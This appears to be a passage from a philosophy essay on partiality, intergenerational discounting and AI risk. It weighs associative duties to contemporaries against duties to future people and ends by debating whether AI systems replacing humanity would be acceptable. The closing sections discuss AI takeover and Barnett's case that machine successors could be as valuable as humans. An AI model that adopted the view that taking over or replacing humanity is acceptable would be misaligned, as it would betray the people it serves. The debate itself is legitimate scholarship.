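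The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose view Brewer-Davis discusses at length, thinks that a history of encounters gives people reasons to favour each other. If a traveller gets help from a different stranger at each stage of a journey, he owes each of them some thanks. If he gets the same help from a single companion, he owes the companion a concern that continues after he has returned the favours. Trivial encounters, like passing someone at the door of a train, don't count. A common history or situation, such as attending the same school, can also give people reasons to favour each other. Brewer-Davis objects that Kolodny never explains why encounters matter. She thinks they matter because people who deal with each other over time influence each other, and this influence connects them.

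Keller (2013), in *Partiality*, thinks that both approaches misidentify the source of the duty. You save a drowning friend for her own sake, not because her death would end the friendship, so he thinks your reason comes from her worth as a person. A drowning stranger has the same worth, so Keller has to explain why you should save your friend first. He answers that two people's equal value can give different people different reasons to act. Other philosophers say that a relationship strengthens a reason everyone has. Anybody has a reason to pull your friend out of the water, and the friendship makes yours stronger. If they are right, a person born in 2150 gives us the same basic reasons as a person alive today, unless being alive at the same time as someone strengthens those reasons.

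Some philosophers think that these duties are just cases of duties we could have to anyone, such as keeping promises, returning benefits or protecting people who are vulnerable to our actions. This view avoids a conflict with impartiality, but it doesn't match how people think. A father would be puzzled to hear that his daughter visits him because he is vulnerable. If vulnerability is what matters, the view also fails to put existing people first, because people born after us are at least as vulnerable to our decisions about AI as anyone alive today, since they can't vote, protest or move somewhere safer.

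### People who never agreed and people left out

People don't choose their parents, so it can seem unfair that they owe them extra duties. Scheffler calls this the voluntarist objection. One reply is that people implicitly accept such duties by forming a relationship or enjoying its benefits. That works fairly well for friends and spouses, but young children can't agree to look after their parents in return for being raised. Most people would sooner give up the objection than the duty. They already accept duties to strangers that they never agreed to, such as warning someone that her drink has been poisoned.

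An objector can answer that the woman's claim depends on what she is, while a mother's extra claim depends on an accident of birth. This is a fair point, and it means that a role nobody chose can't create a duty merely because other people expect one. A concentration camp commandant's role came with expectations, but they gave him no moral reason to meet them. Defenders of associative duties therefore usually add that the relationship must be valuable, or at least not unjust. Nobody chooses their contemporaries, so anyone who thinks that being born at about the same time creates duties has to show what is valuable about that tie.

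The other standard objection is that these duties are unfair to outsiders. Scheffler imagines three people who have no ties and owe each other the same. Two of them join a group whose members must put each other first. The third did nothing to cause this, but he now comes last with both of them, although he owes them as much as before. The members have both the enjoyment of belonging to the group and stronger claims to help. Scheffler calls this the distributive objection, and it is strongest when the members are also richer than the outsider.

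Defenders can reply that the members owe the outsider no less than before and have only taken on extra duties to each other. That is true while there is enough help for everyone, but Lange points out that the outsider always loses when the members can't help both the outsider and each other. Defenders can also reply that close relationships are among the best things in life and can't exist unless people put each other first. But as Scheffler notes, this explains why people may favour their friends, not why they must, and it still leaves the outsider's interests to be weighed.

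Future people would be less protected than most outsiders, who have friends of their own to put them first. People born in 2150 will have such friends too, but those friends cannot go back and make AI safer in 2026. The objection is therefore very strong if the living favour each other at the risk of leaving later generations powerless. It is weaker if the risk is extinction, because it is unclear that someone who never exists has been treated unfairly.

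### Whether everyone alive shares a bond

Even if associative duties survive these objections, they justify favouring all existing people only if all 8.3 billion of them share a relationship that future people lack. Shared history is one candidate. Soldiers who fought in the same war often feel solidarity even if they never met, and perhaps people who lived through the Great Recession and the Syrian civil war have something similar. Mogensen finds this somewhat plausible but thinks any reasons it gives us "must surely be very weak". He seems right, since families in Nebraska saw on the news the war that destroyed the homes of families in Aleppo. By Brewer-Davis's test, two such families would hardly be connected, because neither has influenced the other.

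Shared history also does not separate existing people from future ones. A two-year-old girl will probably share about seventy years of history with children conceived next year, but only a few years with a man who is now ninety. If shared history creates the bond, she is closer to the children who don't exist yet.

Cooperation is a better candidate, because people on different continents do work together, and some philosophers argue that the global economy creates associative duties. But many working relationships give people reasons to help each other only with the work they share. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* gives the example of a colleague whose work you have reason to support, though you have no such reason to help with his second job. Similarly, buying coffee from an Ethiopian farmer may oblige you to pay her a decent price, but hardly to put her life before lives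 in the next century. Cooperation also crosses generations, since today's twenty-year-olds expect people not yet born to pay taxes towards their pensions.

Citizens share laws and institutions, so citizenship has a stronger claim to create duties than merely being alive at the same time. However, it leaves out most people now alive, whatever the country, and also covers future citizens. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that a community creates duties only if its members believe they owe each other something special and its practices show equal concern for them all. Many countries would struggle to meet that standard. The world's present population falls much further short of it, since few people even think of it as a group with its own membership.

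AI makes people now alive depend on one another, because one company's mistake could kill everyone. This gives them a common interest in preventing mistakes, and perhaps a duty to cooperate. But passengers on the same plane also share a danger, and they don't owe each other what relatives do. Dependence also doesn't have to be mutual to create duties. Parents have duties to a newborn because the newborn depends on them. If one-sided dependence is enough, people now alive also have duties to future people, who depend on them.

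Being human is the one thing everyone alive certainly has in common, and Scheffler mentions it as a social bond "if it can be called that". The philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes a relation of "mutual recognition" between people who live by principles that others could not reasonably reject, and he thinks it is worth seeking for its own sake. Scheffler doubts that this relation exists, according to Vandieken (2022). If it does, it is hard to see why it should include only people already born, since we can also ask which principles people in 2150 could reasonably reject.

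Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, thinks that nearness in time can by itself strengthen duties, much as family ties do. He imagines a woman who can disable only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 in seventy years. Many people he has asked would disable the first. But the example supports only a small preference for the nearer group, since 5,000 is not much less than 6,000. This also isn't a preference for people now alive, because Lloyd measures the time from the decision to the harm, and some of the people who die in seventy years could be today's toddlers.

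People now alive might still take priority even if no single bond joins them all. Mogensen imagines three people drowning, two of whom have mothers on the shore. The mothers can save two people, but only if they work together. Neither mother alone has a reason to prefer the other's son to the stranger, yet together they clearly have most reason to save both sons. This reasoning could extend to the whole world, since nearly everyone alive is somebody's child, parent or friend, while nobody has met the people who will be born in 2150. If humanity decided jointly about AI, perhaps it could add up all these ties.

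This seems to be the best argument for an associative duty to existing people in general, but it has gaps. Mogensen admits that a mother's reason can't simply pass to a group, because no group is anyone's mother. Future people are also not much like the stranger in the water, since they will be descendants of people now alive. And companies and governments are making separate decisions about AI, rather than humanity making a joint one, so they would need reasons of their own.

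### Ageing parents and young children

The ties that most clearly create duties are narrower, and they can conflict over AI. Suppose the researcher's father is 80, with a 5% chance of dying in the next year, and her son is a healthy eight-year-old. Launching superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and each year of waiting cuts that risk by a tenth. With a launch now, each of them has an 80% chance of surviving to benefit from the new medicine. Waiting a year raises her son's chance to 82% and lowers her father's to about 78%, so her father loses about as much as her son gains.

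A ten-year wait would raise her son's chance to 93% and lower her father's to 56%, even if his yearly risk of dying did not rise with age. If she cares about them equally, her father's loss outweighs her son's gain. With two children, the gains and the loss would be roughly equal. If her son had a fatal muscle disease, she would have reason to hurry for both of them.

But associative duties depend on more than adding up chances of survival. Keller argues that children owe their ageing parents special goods, which parents can get only from that relationship. A daughter's company is such a good, but a cure for Alzheimer's disease is not, because it would work just as well if a stranger discovered it. On this account, her duty to her father gives little support to faster AI. The idea that she must repay him for raising her would give more support, but Keller rejects it.

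Her duty to her son is probably stronger. People condemn parents who neglect their children more harshly than almost anyone else, and they see protecting a child from danger as a central part of a parent's duty. If she helps to launch a system that kills everyone, she will have helped to kill her son, and ordinary morality treats harming one's own child as especially bad. If she helps to delay it, she will only have failed to save her father. Her father can also release her from her duty to him, while her son is too young to release her.

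In practice, neither duty has much bearing on her career. If her work brought the launch forward by an hour, which would be a lot for one person, her father's chance of living to see it would rise by about six in a million. She would probably help him more by checking that he takes the right pills. The duties matter more for what she may ask of the people in charge, though their positions give them duties of a different kind.

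### Communities that outlast their members

The communitarian philosopher Avner de-Shalit argues that a moral community can extend over generations, so some of the duties of membership are towards people who don't exist yet. A Welsh speaker, for example, belongs to a community that is much older than she is and that she may hope will survive her. As Lloyd summarises de-Shalit's view, we should give priority to people closer to us in time to the extent that they belong more fully to the same community. This puts our grandchildren ahead of people in the year 3000, but it doesn't put everyone now alive ahead of everyone born later, because the Welsh speaker may share more with the pupils of her village school in 2060 than with most people alive today.

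Duties that come from belonging to a community can give its members a reason to slow AI down. Extinction would end every community at once. No future members would exist to complain, but present members could, since many have worked for something they expected to last. If humanity survived under the control of AI systems or a few powerful people, later members could complain too.

Some communitarians, such as Michael Sandel, trace these duties to the way communities make us who we are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that bad influences also form people. A woman who grows up in a sexist society does not owe its men obedience. De-Shalit's view therefore needs the condition that applies to other associative duties, that the relationship is worth having. Nobody has an associative duty to preserve a community that survives only by oppressing its members.

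The view also runs into trouble when a decision may change the community itself. If superintelligence transformed language, work and belief within a decade, people born in 2100 might have little in common with us, and the view would imply that we owe them less. A generation could then reduce its duties to later people by speeding up AI, which can't be right. A more plausible view is that members of a valuable community owe it to each other not to break it up without good reason. That would favour a pace that gives schools, courts and churches time to adapt, but it would not justify letting many people die merely to keep those institutions as they are.

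## Whether concern may fade with each later generation

Most people care about their grandchildren but hardly think about their descendants in the year 3000. If relationships justify that difference, our concern might shrink gradually with each generation rather than drop suddenly between people alive today and people not yet conceived. Economists can already describe such a decline, because they routinely count later benefits for less than earlier ones.

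### The discount rate

A government that builds a flood barrier takes money from people now to benefit people later. The discount rate, r, is the lowest riskless yearly return at which such a project is worth paying for. (It has nothing to do with the r in Bostrom's model, which was the speed of safety research.) Economists usually calculate it with a formula that the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928:

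r = δ + ηg

The growth rate, g, is how fast consumption rises each year, including health, leisure and the environment as well as goods. Eta (η) is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. So ηg discounts later benefits because the people who get them will probably be better off. Delta (δ) is the rate of pure time preference, which discounts well-being simply because it comes later.

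Nordhaus sets δ at 1.5% a year. Nicholas Stern, who led the British government's review of the economics of climate change, sets it at 0.1%. If both expected growth of 2% a year and set η at 1, Nordhaus would discount at 3.5% a year and Stern at 2.1%. Nordhaus would then spend up to about $32,000 today to prevent $1 million of damage in 100 years, and Stern would spend up to about $125,000.

Stern's 0.1% is his figure for the yearly chance that humanity dies out, in which case nobody would be there to enjoy the benefits. It isn't a pure time preference, which he thinks is ethically indefensible. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, point out that δ should include only the background risk, meaning the part that doesn't depend on the decision. A government therefore shouldn't give the future less weight because its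 own AI launch might destroy it.

The case for caution about AI depends heavily on the choice of δ. About 130 million babies are born each year. If that continued for ever, and each life counted equally before discounting, a δ of 1.5% would make all those lives together worth 130 million ÷ 0.015, or about 8.7 billion, lives today. Extinction would then be only about twice as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive. With no discount and 100 trillion future lives at stake, extinction would be about 12,000 times as bad as those deaths.

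### Discounting for kinship

*The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿* takes its title from Stern's remark that only one ethical argument for a positive δ had any traction. Mogensen calls the paper's argument discounting for kinship. The people born into the next generation will be our children, or our nieces and nephews if we have no children. Ordinary morality allows or requires us to be strongly partial to them. It allows somewhat less partiality to our grandchildren, and less again with each later generation. The discount depends on distance in the family tree, which tends to increase with time, and not on time itself. "Family" can include adopted children or anyone else whose place in it gives relatives a reason to care.

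As with Mogensen's reply to Caney, nobody has to think that later people have a lower moral status. But δ must then express the point of view of a particular group rather than an impartial judgement of how good an outcome is. Ramsey's formula has utilitarian origins, so some philosophers assume that economists who use it must be aiming at impartiality. Kelleher (2017) argues in *Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics* that the standard philosophical account attributes to economists a commitment they need not accept. However, the article ends with an argument that, if sound, would defeat pure time preference as economists now use it.

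In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit accepted that we may care less about our grandchildren than about our children. He denied that this justifies an ordinary discount rate, partly because kinship seems irrelevant when we inflict grave harm. If the United States resumed atmospheric nuclear tests and expected the fallout to kill several people, it would be wrong to move the tests to the Indian Ocean just so that the dead would be foreigners. Parfit thought we could say the same about harming our remote successors.

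Mogensen answers that special relationships clearly affect the morality of harm, and uses a trolley example much like the earlier one about the driver's brother. Dante also treated murdering a relative as especially bad, and put people who did it in the pit of hell nearest to Satan. Mogensen adds that the non-identity problem makes it hard to say that a policy harms people in the distant future at all, though he doesn't conclude that their suffering is unimportant.

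The trolley example shows that kinship can strengthen the duty not to harm a relative, but not that it weakens the duty not to harm a stranger, which is the duty at issue in Parfit's nuclear tests. A hasty AI launch is much more like the tests, since the people who ordered it would be creating the danger and could wait. So Parfit's objection still counts against using kinship to excuse a launch, even if it doesn't count against someone who helps her own children first.

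Parfit also thought that a discount for kinship should level off. It may matter whether someone is our child or our grandchild, but hardly whether she belongs to the fifteenth or sixteenth generation. Mogensen explains this by treating kinship as a "top up" to the concern we owe everyone. Once the top-up has faded, a remote descendant should still count for as much as a stranger.

Suppose a stranger has a weight of 1 and your child a weight of 100, and the top-up of 99 halves with every thirty-year generation. Your grandchild then has a weight of 50.5, and a descendant in the tenth generation about 1.2. The discount rate falls from 2.3% a year between your children and grandchildren to 0.3% a year by the tenth generation. With a constant rate of 1.5% instead, descendants born more than about 310 years after your children would count for less than strangers.

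Mogensen agrees that δ has to fall over time. Many economists dislike a falling δ because it leads people to make plans that they or their successors will want to undo. People today might save money for the generation of 2256 instead of the generation of 2226, because both are distant and the later one could use it better. But the parents of the 2226 generation will want to spend it on their children. The philosopher John Broome calls such policymaking incoherent. Mogensen replies that a society two centuries from now will consist entirely of different people with different loyalties, and that two people who disagree aren't contradicting themselves the way one person does when she both believes and denies something.

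Lloyd describes how even a single good person could be in this position. A man whose wife is an archaeologist is setting up a charity. A reliable oracle tells him that she will die in a few decades and that he will then marry a cancer researcher. He has some reason now to tie the money permanently to a museum of his wife's discoveries, although he knows he will later have reason to want it for cancer research.

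A long ban on AI could have the same problem. People who agreed to it for the sake of distant descendants would pass it on to others with dying parents and young children of their own. Those people would have as much reason to favour their families as we have to favour ours.

### How little a descendant may count

Mogensen rejects a ratio of 1,710 to one as excessive. He suggests that, leaving aside the risk of extinction, a future person's well-being should never get less than 1/500 of the weight we give our own. A constant discount rate of 1.5% a year would take the weight below that floor after about 417 years, and down to about one three-millionth after a thousand.

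Mogensen doesn't derive the number 500, but it already seems generous as a rough limit on what kinship can justify when lives are at stake. His own example of the parent who buys an expensive present seems to allow weights in the thousands, but people may be more generous to their children with presents than with other people's lives. Someone who buys her son a bicycle instead of giving the money to charity may still think it monstrous to let 1,710 strangers drown to save him.

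Whether there is a floor on concern for future people matters more than how high the floor is. Under a constant discount, the combined weight of all future people has an upper limit, however long humanity lasts. With a floor, that weight keeps growing as more people are born. If each future life counts for 1/500 of a life today, a hundred trillion future lives count for as much as 200 billion lives today.

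Mogensen therefore concludes that discounting for kinship doesn't protect the present generation from demands for very great sacrifices. Many economists hoped that pure time preference would. Kenneth Arrow calculated that without it, each generation might have to save at least two-thirds of its income, which he thought an unacceptable strain. Mogensen notes that different assumptions about technical progress could lower the figure, but he thinks we may have to accept that we owe the future a great deal.

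Parfit had a simpler answer to Arrow's worry. If we believe that no generation has to make more than a certain sacrifice, we should say so rather than pretend that later people matter less. Suppose the same sacrifice would let us prevent either a small catastrophe soon or a large one much later. A limit on sacrifice gives us no reason to prevent the small one instead, but a discount rate might. For the same reason, a limit could excuse people from giving up their lives for distant generations without excusing them from safety measures that would delay a cure by a week.

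### Humanity as one family

Discounting for kinship covers only a person's own descendants, so it gives nobody a reason to prefer strangers born soon to strangers born later. Every family would also have its own discounts, so no single δ could apply to future generations as a whole.

Mogensen thinks these difficulties disappear when humanity makes a decision together. He calls this global collectivism and bases it on the earlier case of the two mothers, who together have most reason to save both their sons although neither alone has a reason to prefer the other's. Similarly, no individual has a reason to care more about everyone born in the next generation than about everyone born a century later. But the next generation will be the children of people now alive, so all of us together may have such a reason. From this point of view there are no strangers in the future either, because everyone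 will descend from somebody alive today. Mogensen's main example is climate policy, but he also names the risks of AI and dangerous biotechnology.

Mogensen argues that humanity still could not discount as steeply as it liked, even though there would then be no living strangers for its descendants to count for less than. It is only an accident that no other human beings exist, and an accident shouldn't change what we owe our descendants. If we discovered human beings on another planet, it would presumably be wrong to save one of our own rather than 1,710 of them.

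A more basic problem with using kinship to favour the living is that it doesn't separate them from future people. A woman who has one child and will have another in 2029 will be as closely related to the second as to the first. At the present birth rate, about four billion people will be born in the next thirty years. Humanity, as a family, may care more about them than about the people of 2200, but it has little reason to care less about them than about their older siblings. If a launch killed everyone, a family that looked only one generation ahead would count about four billion lost lives in addition to those of the 8.3 billion people now alive.

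Mogensen also leaves open what the "world community now" is. It could be all living individuals, or a group of states such as those that signed the United Nations climate convention. Those states meet every year and have a procedure for making decisions, so one can think of them as an agent with reasons. Eight billion individuals have no such procedure. Perhaps they can share reasons without being an agent, much as the students in a class can number twelve although no single student does. But that doesn't explain how parents' reasons combine into a reason for everybody, or whether anyone must then act on it. If the United States and China agreed on a pace for AI, most of the world's parents would have no part in the decision.

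On Mogensen's view, we must favour our closer descendants over more distant ones to some degree, and may favour them a good deal more. People now alive may also put themselves ahead of their descendants, but they are free to put their descendants first, as parents often do. That freedom is plausible for a grandfather who gives up his own treatment so that his family can keep the house. It is harder to extend to a whole generation, because the people who choose the sacrifice may not be the ones who bear it. If healthy forty-year-olds delayed AI for their grandchildren's sake, the people who died waiting would mostly be old, and the freedom to sacrifice oneself doesn't include the freedom to sacrifice other people.

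### Nearness in time itself

Lloyd claims that nearness in time itself strengthens duties, whether or not the people involved are related. On this view, which he calls Robust Temporalism, we are sometimes required, not just permitted, to save fewer people soon instead of more people later.

His argument starts from the fact that nobody can affect the past or send a signal faster than light. At any moment, therefore, each of us can influence only part of the universe, which Lloyd calls our region of moral concern. In his example of the two missiles, the woman in the bunker shares almost all of her region with the people the first missile would kill in five days. She shares less of it with the people the second would kill in seventy years, because they will be unable to affect the events of those seventy years. Lloyd thinks that sharing this moral burden strengthens duties, somewhat as friendship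 does.

Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that people owe each other more because they could share duties. If people of the present generation had owned slaves, they would all have owed reparations to the people they enslaved, a duty nobody born later could have shared. It would be absurd if people now alive owed each other more because of that possibility. Lloyd could count only the burdens people actually share, but that also has odd results. A divorced man and his ex-wife share duties to their children. If she and their daughter were trapped in a fire, his tie to her as a fellow parent might give him a stronger reason to rescue her than to rescue their daughter, which can't be right.

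Lloyd's argument also covers only people who can have duties themselves, as he acknowledges. A newborn baby has no duties and so no region of moral concern. The argument therefore doesn't strengthen our duties to babies, although they are existing people and have more life to lose than anyone else.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary people discount future lives. Lloyd cites a survey by Shane Frederick in which the median participant thought that saving 324 people a hundred years from now was as good as saving 100 this year. This implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year, not far from Nordhaus's. But 64% of participants called a death next year and a death in a hundred years equally bad, and Frederick suspected that people take the wording of such questions as a hint that later lives should count for less. Lloyd replies that two outcomes can be equally bad even if we have a stronger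 duty to prevent one of them.

Like Parfit, Lloyd thinks the discount must level off. If the rate were constant, we would have to let a billion people die at some distant date to save one person today, which he finds extremely implausible. But he may let concern for future people fall further than Mogensen does. He considers a donor with $3,500, which could save one person from malaria or, on a very optimistic estimate, allow 500 more people to live in the future by preventing an engineered pandemic. Lloyd finds it reasonable to say that saving one person tomorrow is a stronger duty than saving 500 in a million years. If so, the donor should save the person from malaria.

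Putting one contemporary above 500 later people is a lot for nearness in time alone to justify. Preferring to save 5,000 people now over 6,000 in seventy years requires a discount of only about 0.26% a year, and at that rate the weight would take almost 2,400 years to fall to 1/500. Anyone who favours contemporaries this strongly must also think that being alive at roughly the same time matters more than most people think shared citizenship does.

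### Who else can help

Beard and Kaczmarek, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, borrow Lloyd's point that we can affect only the future but draw a different conclusion from it. They argue that only people alive now can still help the people of today, while the people of 2150 can get help from us, from everyone in between and from each other. So if we cared equally about everyone, later people would receive more care in total.

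Beard and Kaczmarek compare this to a mining accident. Injured miners are trapped in two shafts, A and B, and rescuers can crawl from A to B but not back. You are in shaft A and can save one person. Although all the miners matter equally, they think you should favour those in A, because nobody in B can reach them. They take impartiality to mean that everyone should receive equal care, which does not require each of us to care equally for everyone.

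Beard and Kaczmarek also think it unfair to make people do all the work just because they are well placed to do it. A miner climbing out of a collapsed shaft could free the people she passes more easily than rescuers from the surface could, but she can reasonably expect the rescuers to come down and help. Similarly, money invested now can do a great deal of good in two hundred years, but that alone doesn't oblige us to invest it. They suggest that it is fair to demand a sacrifice only if its later benefits exceed what is given up by more than the long-term rate of interest.

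This seems a better reason for favouring the present than mere nearness in time, because it explains why timing matters. It works well for problems that later people can solve themselves. If we leave them a somewhat poorer world with good science, they can make it richer. But it gives no reason to neglect a catastrophe that only we can prevent. An 80-year-old with heart disease depends entirely on people now alive, and if we are about to launch a system that might kill us all, so does everyone who could live after 2100. Later generations also couldn't recover if AI had permanently disempowered them.

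Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that a time preference does little to weaken the case for preventing extinction and mainly reduces our obligation to make a long future slightly better. They contrast this with Bostrom's early argument that humanity should hurry towards technological maturity because every year of delay loses an astronomical amount of future well-being. Discounting the future weakens this reason to hurry, and Beard and Kaczmarek think the rush itself causes many of the dangers. They are right about small improvements, but whether the case for preventing extinction stays strong depends on how the discount changes over time. A constant 1.5% discount would weaken it enormously. If the weight given to later lives instead levelled off at 1/500, those lives together would still be worth many times as much as the lives of people now alive.

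## Favouring humans over AI systems

People who argue for slowing AI usually count human extinction as the loss of everyone who would have lived later. That would be right if an asteroid sterilised the earth, but AI systems that killed us would still be here afterwards and might build a civilisation of their own. If their lives could be as good as ours, human extinction might not destroy the value of the future.

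### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, who doubts that most people care much about humanity's survival for its own sake, developed this thought in 2025. He was answering effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Many of them defend delay on roughly utilitarian grounds, on which only total well-being matters, whoever has it. His argument goes roughly like this:

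1. The usual case for delay is that even a small cut in the risk of losing the whole future outweighs the benefits of faster progress, and that delay would cut the risk from AI.
2. If AI systems replaced us, the future would not be empty, because they could have lives as valuable as ours.
3. A utilitarian gives equal weight to equal well-being, whether it occurs in a brain or a computer.
4. For a utilitarian, then, replacement by AI would not destroy the future's value. The main loss would be to the people who were alive when it happened.
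5. Those people also stand to gain from faster AI, which may cure the diseases that would otherwise kill them.
6. So people who still think that a small cut in risk justifies a long delay are probably favouring the human species as such.

Barnett compares replacement by AI to the ordinary passing of generations. Unless medicine improves, everyone now alive will be dead in about 120 years, and people we have never met will run the world. He doubts that machine successors would be much worse from an impartial point of view. He doesn't think it would be fine for everyone to die, but people also die while they wait for AI. In one of his examples, a ten-year pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. That reduction would avert about 83 million expected deaths, but about 680 million people would die during the pause.

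However, the argument works only if AI successors would be almost exactly as valuable as human ones, or more so. In Barnett's example, the pause leads to about 600 million more deaths among people now alive than it prevents. If humanity's future would contain 100 trillion lives, one percentage point of risk is equivalent to a trillion of them. An impartial person who expects an AI future to be worth even 0.1% less than a human one should still choose the pause, because 0.1% of a trillion is a billion. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the AI systems would feel nothing would lower the expected value by that much, if they would otherwise do exactly as well as us. But if she expects an AI future to be worth 0.1% more, she should consider a takeover an improvement, even after counting 8.3 billion deaths.

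Nobody can estimate the value of an AI civilisation to within 0.1%. Barnett is right that the usual case for delay relies on a belief about AI successors that few defenders of delay argue for. But the belief can be very modest, and people can hold it without being biased towards humans.

### Whether AI lives would be worth as much

Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could consistently favour delay if AI systems would not be conscious. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's work on AI, is certain that today's systems are not, and calls them "internally hollow" in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026). He thinks consciousness probably evolved to help living things stay alive and may arise only in them, whereas a language model has no body to maintain. If later systems are not conscious either, a world of AI without people would have no more conscious life than one where an asteroid had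 killed everyone.

Many effective altruists believe that consciousness depends on what a system computes, not what it is made of. On this view, known as functionalism, a computer could in principle be as conscious as a brain. Barnett also thinks that preferences can matter morally, and that commercial pressure will produce AI systems with complex preferences. He adds that people who fear AI already assume it will have goals of its own.

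A critic replied that having goals in this sense may not matter morally, since a plant growing towards the light has them too. This seems right. A chess program pursues checkmate, but nobody pities it when it loses. An AI system could likewise be dangerous because it pursues its goals effectively, without being someone whose life can go well or badly.

Barnett says we know too little about AI civilisations to judge whether they would be better or worse than ours. But we do know that human beings are conscious, and AI systems may not be, so the uncertainty isn't the same on both sides. If there is an even chance that an AI civilisation would be worth nothing, it would have to be worth twice as much as ours otherwise for its expected value to match ours. It could be worth that much, because computers might support far more minds than planets can support people.

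If humanity survives, it could still create digital minds, after taking the time to find out whether they feel anything. It could even decide to hand the world over to them, but human extinction could not be reversed. An impartial person can accept this reason for delay without believing that humans matter more. The argument is weaker if humans would treat digital minds badly, and our treatment of farm animals suggests they might.

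AI systems might also be conscious but care about the wrong things. The standard example is a machine that wants only to fill the universe with paperclips. Barnett thinks AI systems will probably have better values than that, because companies train them on human writing and select those that are helpful and kind to users. He suspects that people who trust humans more than AI do so because they are biased towards their own species.

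To test this suspicion, another critic compared three societies. The first is made up of humans much like us. In the second, a genetic quirk makes humans ultimately care only about making paperclips. The third is made up of aliens who resemble us only in feeling pain and pleasure, helping each other and thinking about right and wrong. The critic would welcome the aliens almost as gladly as the humans like us but would be unhappy to see the human paperclip makers take over, so a person can be wary of AI without favouring her own species.

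Barnett answered that expecting better values from evolved beings than from AI may still be a bias. But the relevant AI systems are the ones that would replace us. Killing eight billion people to get control would be strong evidence that a system was not kind, however it had been trained. The evidence would be weaker if AI gained control gradually, as people handed over one job after another.

### Individuals, the species and human values

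Barnett also challenges people who admit that they are partial. He asks why, if we are going to favour someone, we should favour the human species rather than the people now alive. He compares those who put the species first to a nationalist who cares more about his nation than about the people who live in it.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% and a year's delay would lower it to 4.5%. The delay would save about 42 million existing people in expectation, but 62 million would die during that year. If launching AI now would save all 62 million, someone who favours living individuals should launch now. Someone who favours the human species should wait, because the lower risk also means 500 billion more future humans in expectation. Someone who favours human values, such as friendship, fairness and a love of music, should also wait if she thinks AI systems would abandon those values.

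| What someone favours | Humans die out, but AI systems keep human values | Humans live on for ages, but lose those values | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living individuals | Terrible for those it kills | Bad only if it happens in their lifetimes | Launch now |
| The human species | Nearly everything is lost | Little is lost | Wait |
| Human values | Much survives | Nearly everything is lost | Wait, unless AI would share the values |

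Favouring living individuals can justify slowing AI down, because some delays save more living people than die as a result of them. Many living people also want humanity to continue, which is another reason to wait, but that reason lasts only as long as they want this.

Barnett tries to show that this wish is weak. In one of his scenarios, everyone now alive gets a hundred years in utopia and then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens replace them. In the other, everyone gets two brutal years and a painful death, and new human beings replace them. He expects most people to prefer the first scenario. They probably would, but the scenarios differ in how our own lives go as well as in who comes after us. If everyone had the same eighty comfortable years in both, most people would surely want human beings to come next, because they care about the species, even if not enough to accept torture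 for it.

Defenders of human values say they share far more with the next generation of humans, through genes and culture, than with any AI. One of Barnett's critics added that we have inherited promises and institutions from the past, so we have no right to give later generations' influence to machines. Barnett replied that this reasoning is circular. He suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how arbitrary the argument sounds.

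The substitution is less damaging than he thinks. A Canadian may hope and work for her country's courts and songs to outlast her without thinking Canadians superior to anyone, but she may not let a great many people die to preserve them. Partiality to human values seems acceptable within a similar limit, which matters if preserving those values would mean a long delay in medical progress.

### Loyalty to one's species

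*The Human Prejudice*, an essay by the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a well-known defence of favouring our own species. Williams thinks that nothing has a special importance in the universe, humans included, because there is no cosmic point of view from which to measure it. But human beings are important to us. If we hear that people are inside a burning building, we send help without first checking how intelligent or self-aware they are.

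The philosopher Peter Singer calls this favouritism speciesism, which he defines as "a prejudice or attitude of bias" for one's own species and against others (quoted in *Science and Speciesism*). In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, he argues that it resembles racism and sexism in important respects. Williams answers that racists rarely thought skin colour was a reason in itself, and invented stories about intelligence or character when they had to justify themselves. He thinks "It's a human being" needs no such story. Critics could reply that this only shows how deep the prejudice is.

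Williams also points out that the only moral question about animals is how we should treat them, since they cannot argue with us or hold us to a principle. A man who thought this was the only moral question about women would already be prejudiced. No other creature could argue with humans when Williams was writing, but chatbots now do, so this part of his defence is less secure for AI. If AI systems have a point of view behind their arguments, we will have to ask how to live with them as well as how to treat them.

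Williams imagines that situation with aliens. They are kind and reasonable, run peaceful societies better than we do, and intend to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our culture. Some humans collaborate, while others resist under the banner "Defend humanity". He then supposes that the aliens, after studying our history fairly, conclude that this part of the universe would be better without us. People who insist on complete impartiality might have to agree, but for Williams the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

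The example is persuasive partly because it involves self-defence. If aliens came to kill us, we could fight them simply because we wanted to live, without any loyalty to our species. But many people would also resist aliens who merely made us infertile, as in the childless world that Scheffler discusses, so loyalty to the species is probably real too. That loyalty doesn't settle how much people may ask of others for the species' sake, though. A man with a failing heart might be fully loyal to humanity and still object to dying so that humanity could wait for safer AI.

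*A Sensible Speciesism?* defends Williams against Singer and the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who objects that Williams ignores how arbitrary species membership is. Even if the defence succeeds, it shows only that being human can matter, not how much.

### Singer, Kagan and the place of AI

Singer's main argument is that we should give equal consideration to like interests, whatever species has them. Kagan objects that "like" is ambiguous, and Jaquet's *What's Wrong with Speciesism* presents this objection as a dilemma. If like interests are those that make an equal difference to the well-being of those who have them, Singer's principle seems false, because an innocent prisoner's misery seems to matter more than the equal misery of a prisoner who deserves his sentence. If like interests are those that are alike in every morally relevant way, the principle leaves open whether species is morally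 relevant, and Singer had to show that it isn't.

Singer chose the first meaning and replied that punishing the guilty is justified because it deters crime. Jaquet thinks this misses the point, since Kagan was asking whether deserved suffering matters less, not whether we should punish. Parents who put their own child first are another apparent exception to Singer's principle. Kagan also doubts that anyone can do without intuitions here. In a passage that BioEdge quotes, he says it would be hard to find any other support for the moral importance of the line between beings that feel and beings that don't.

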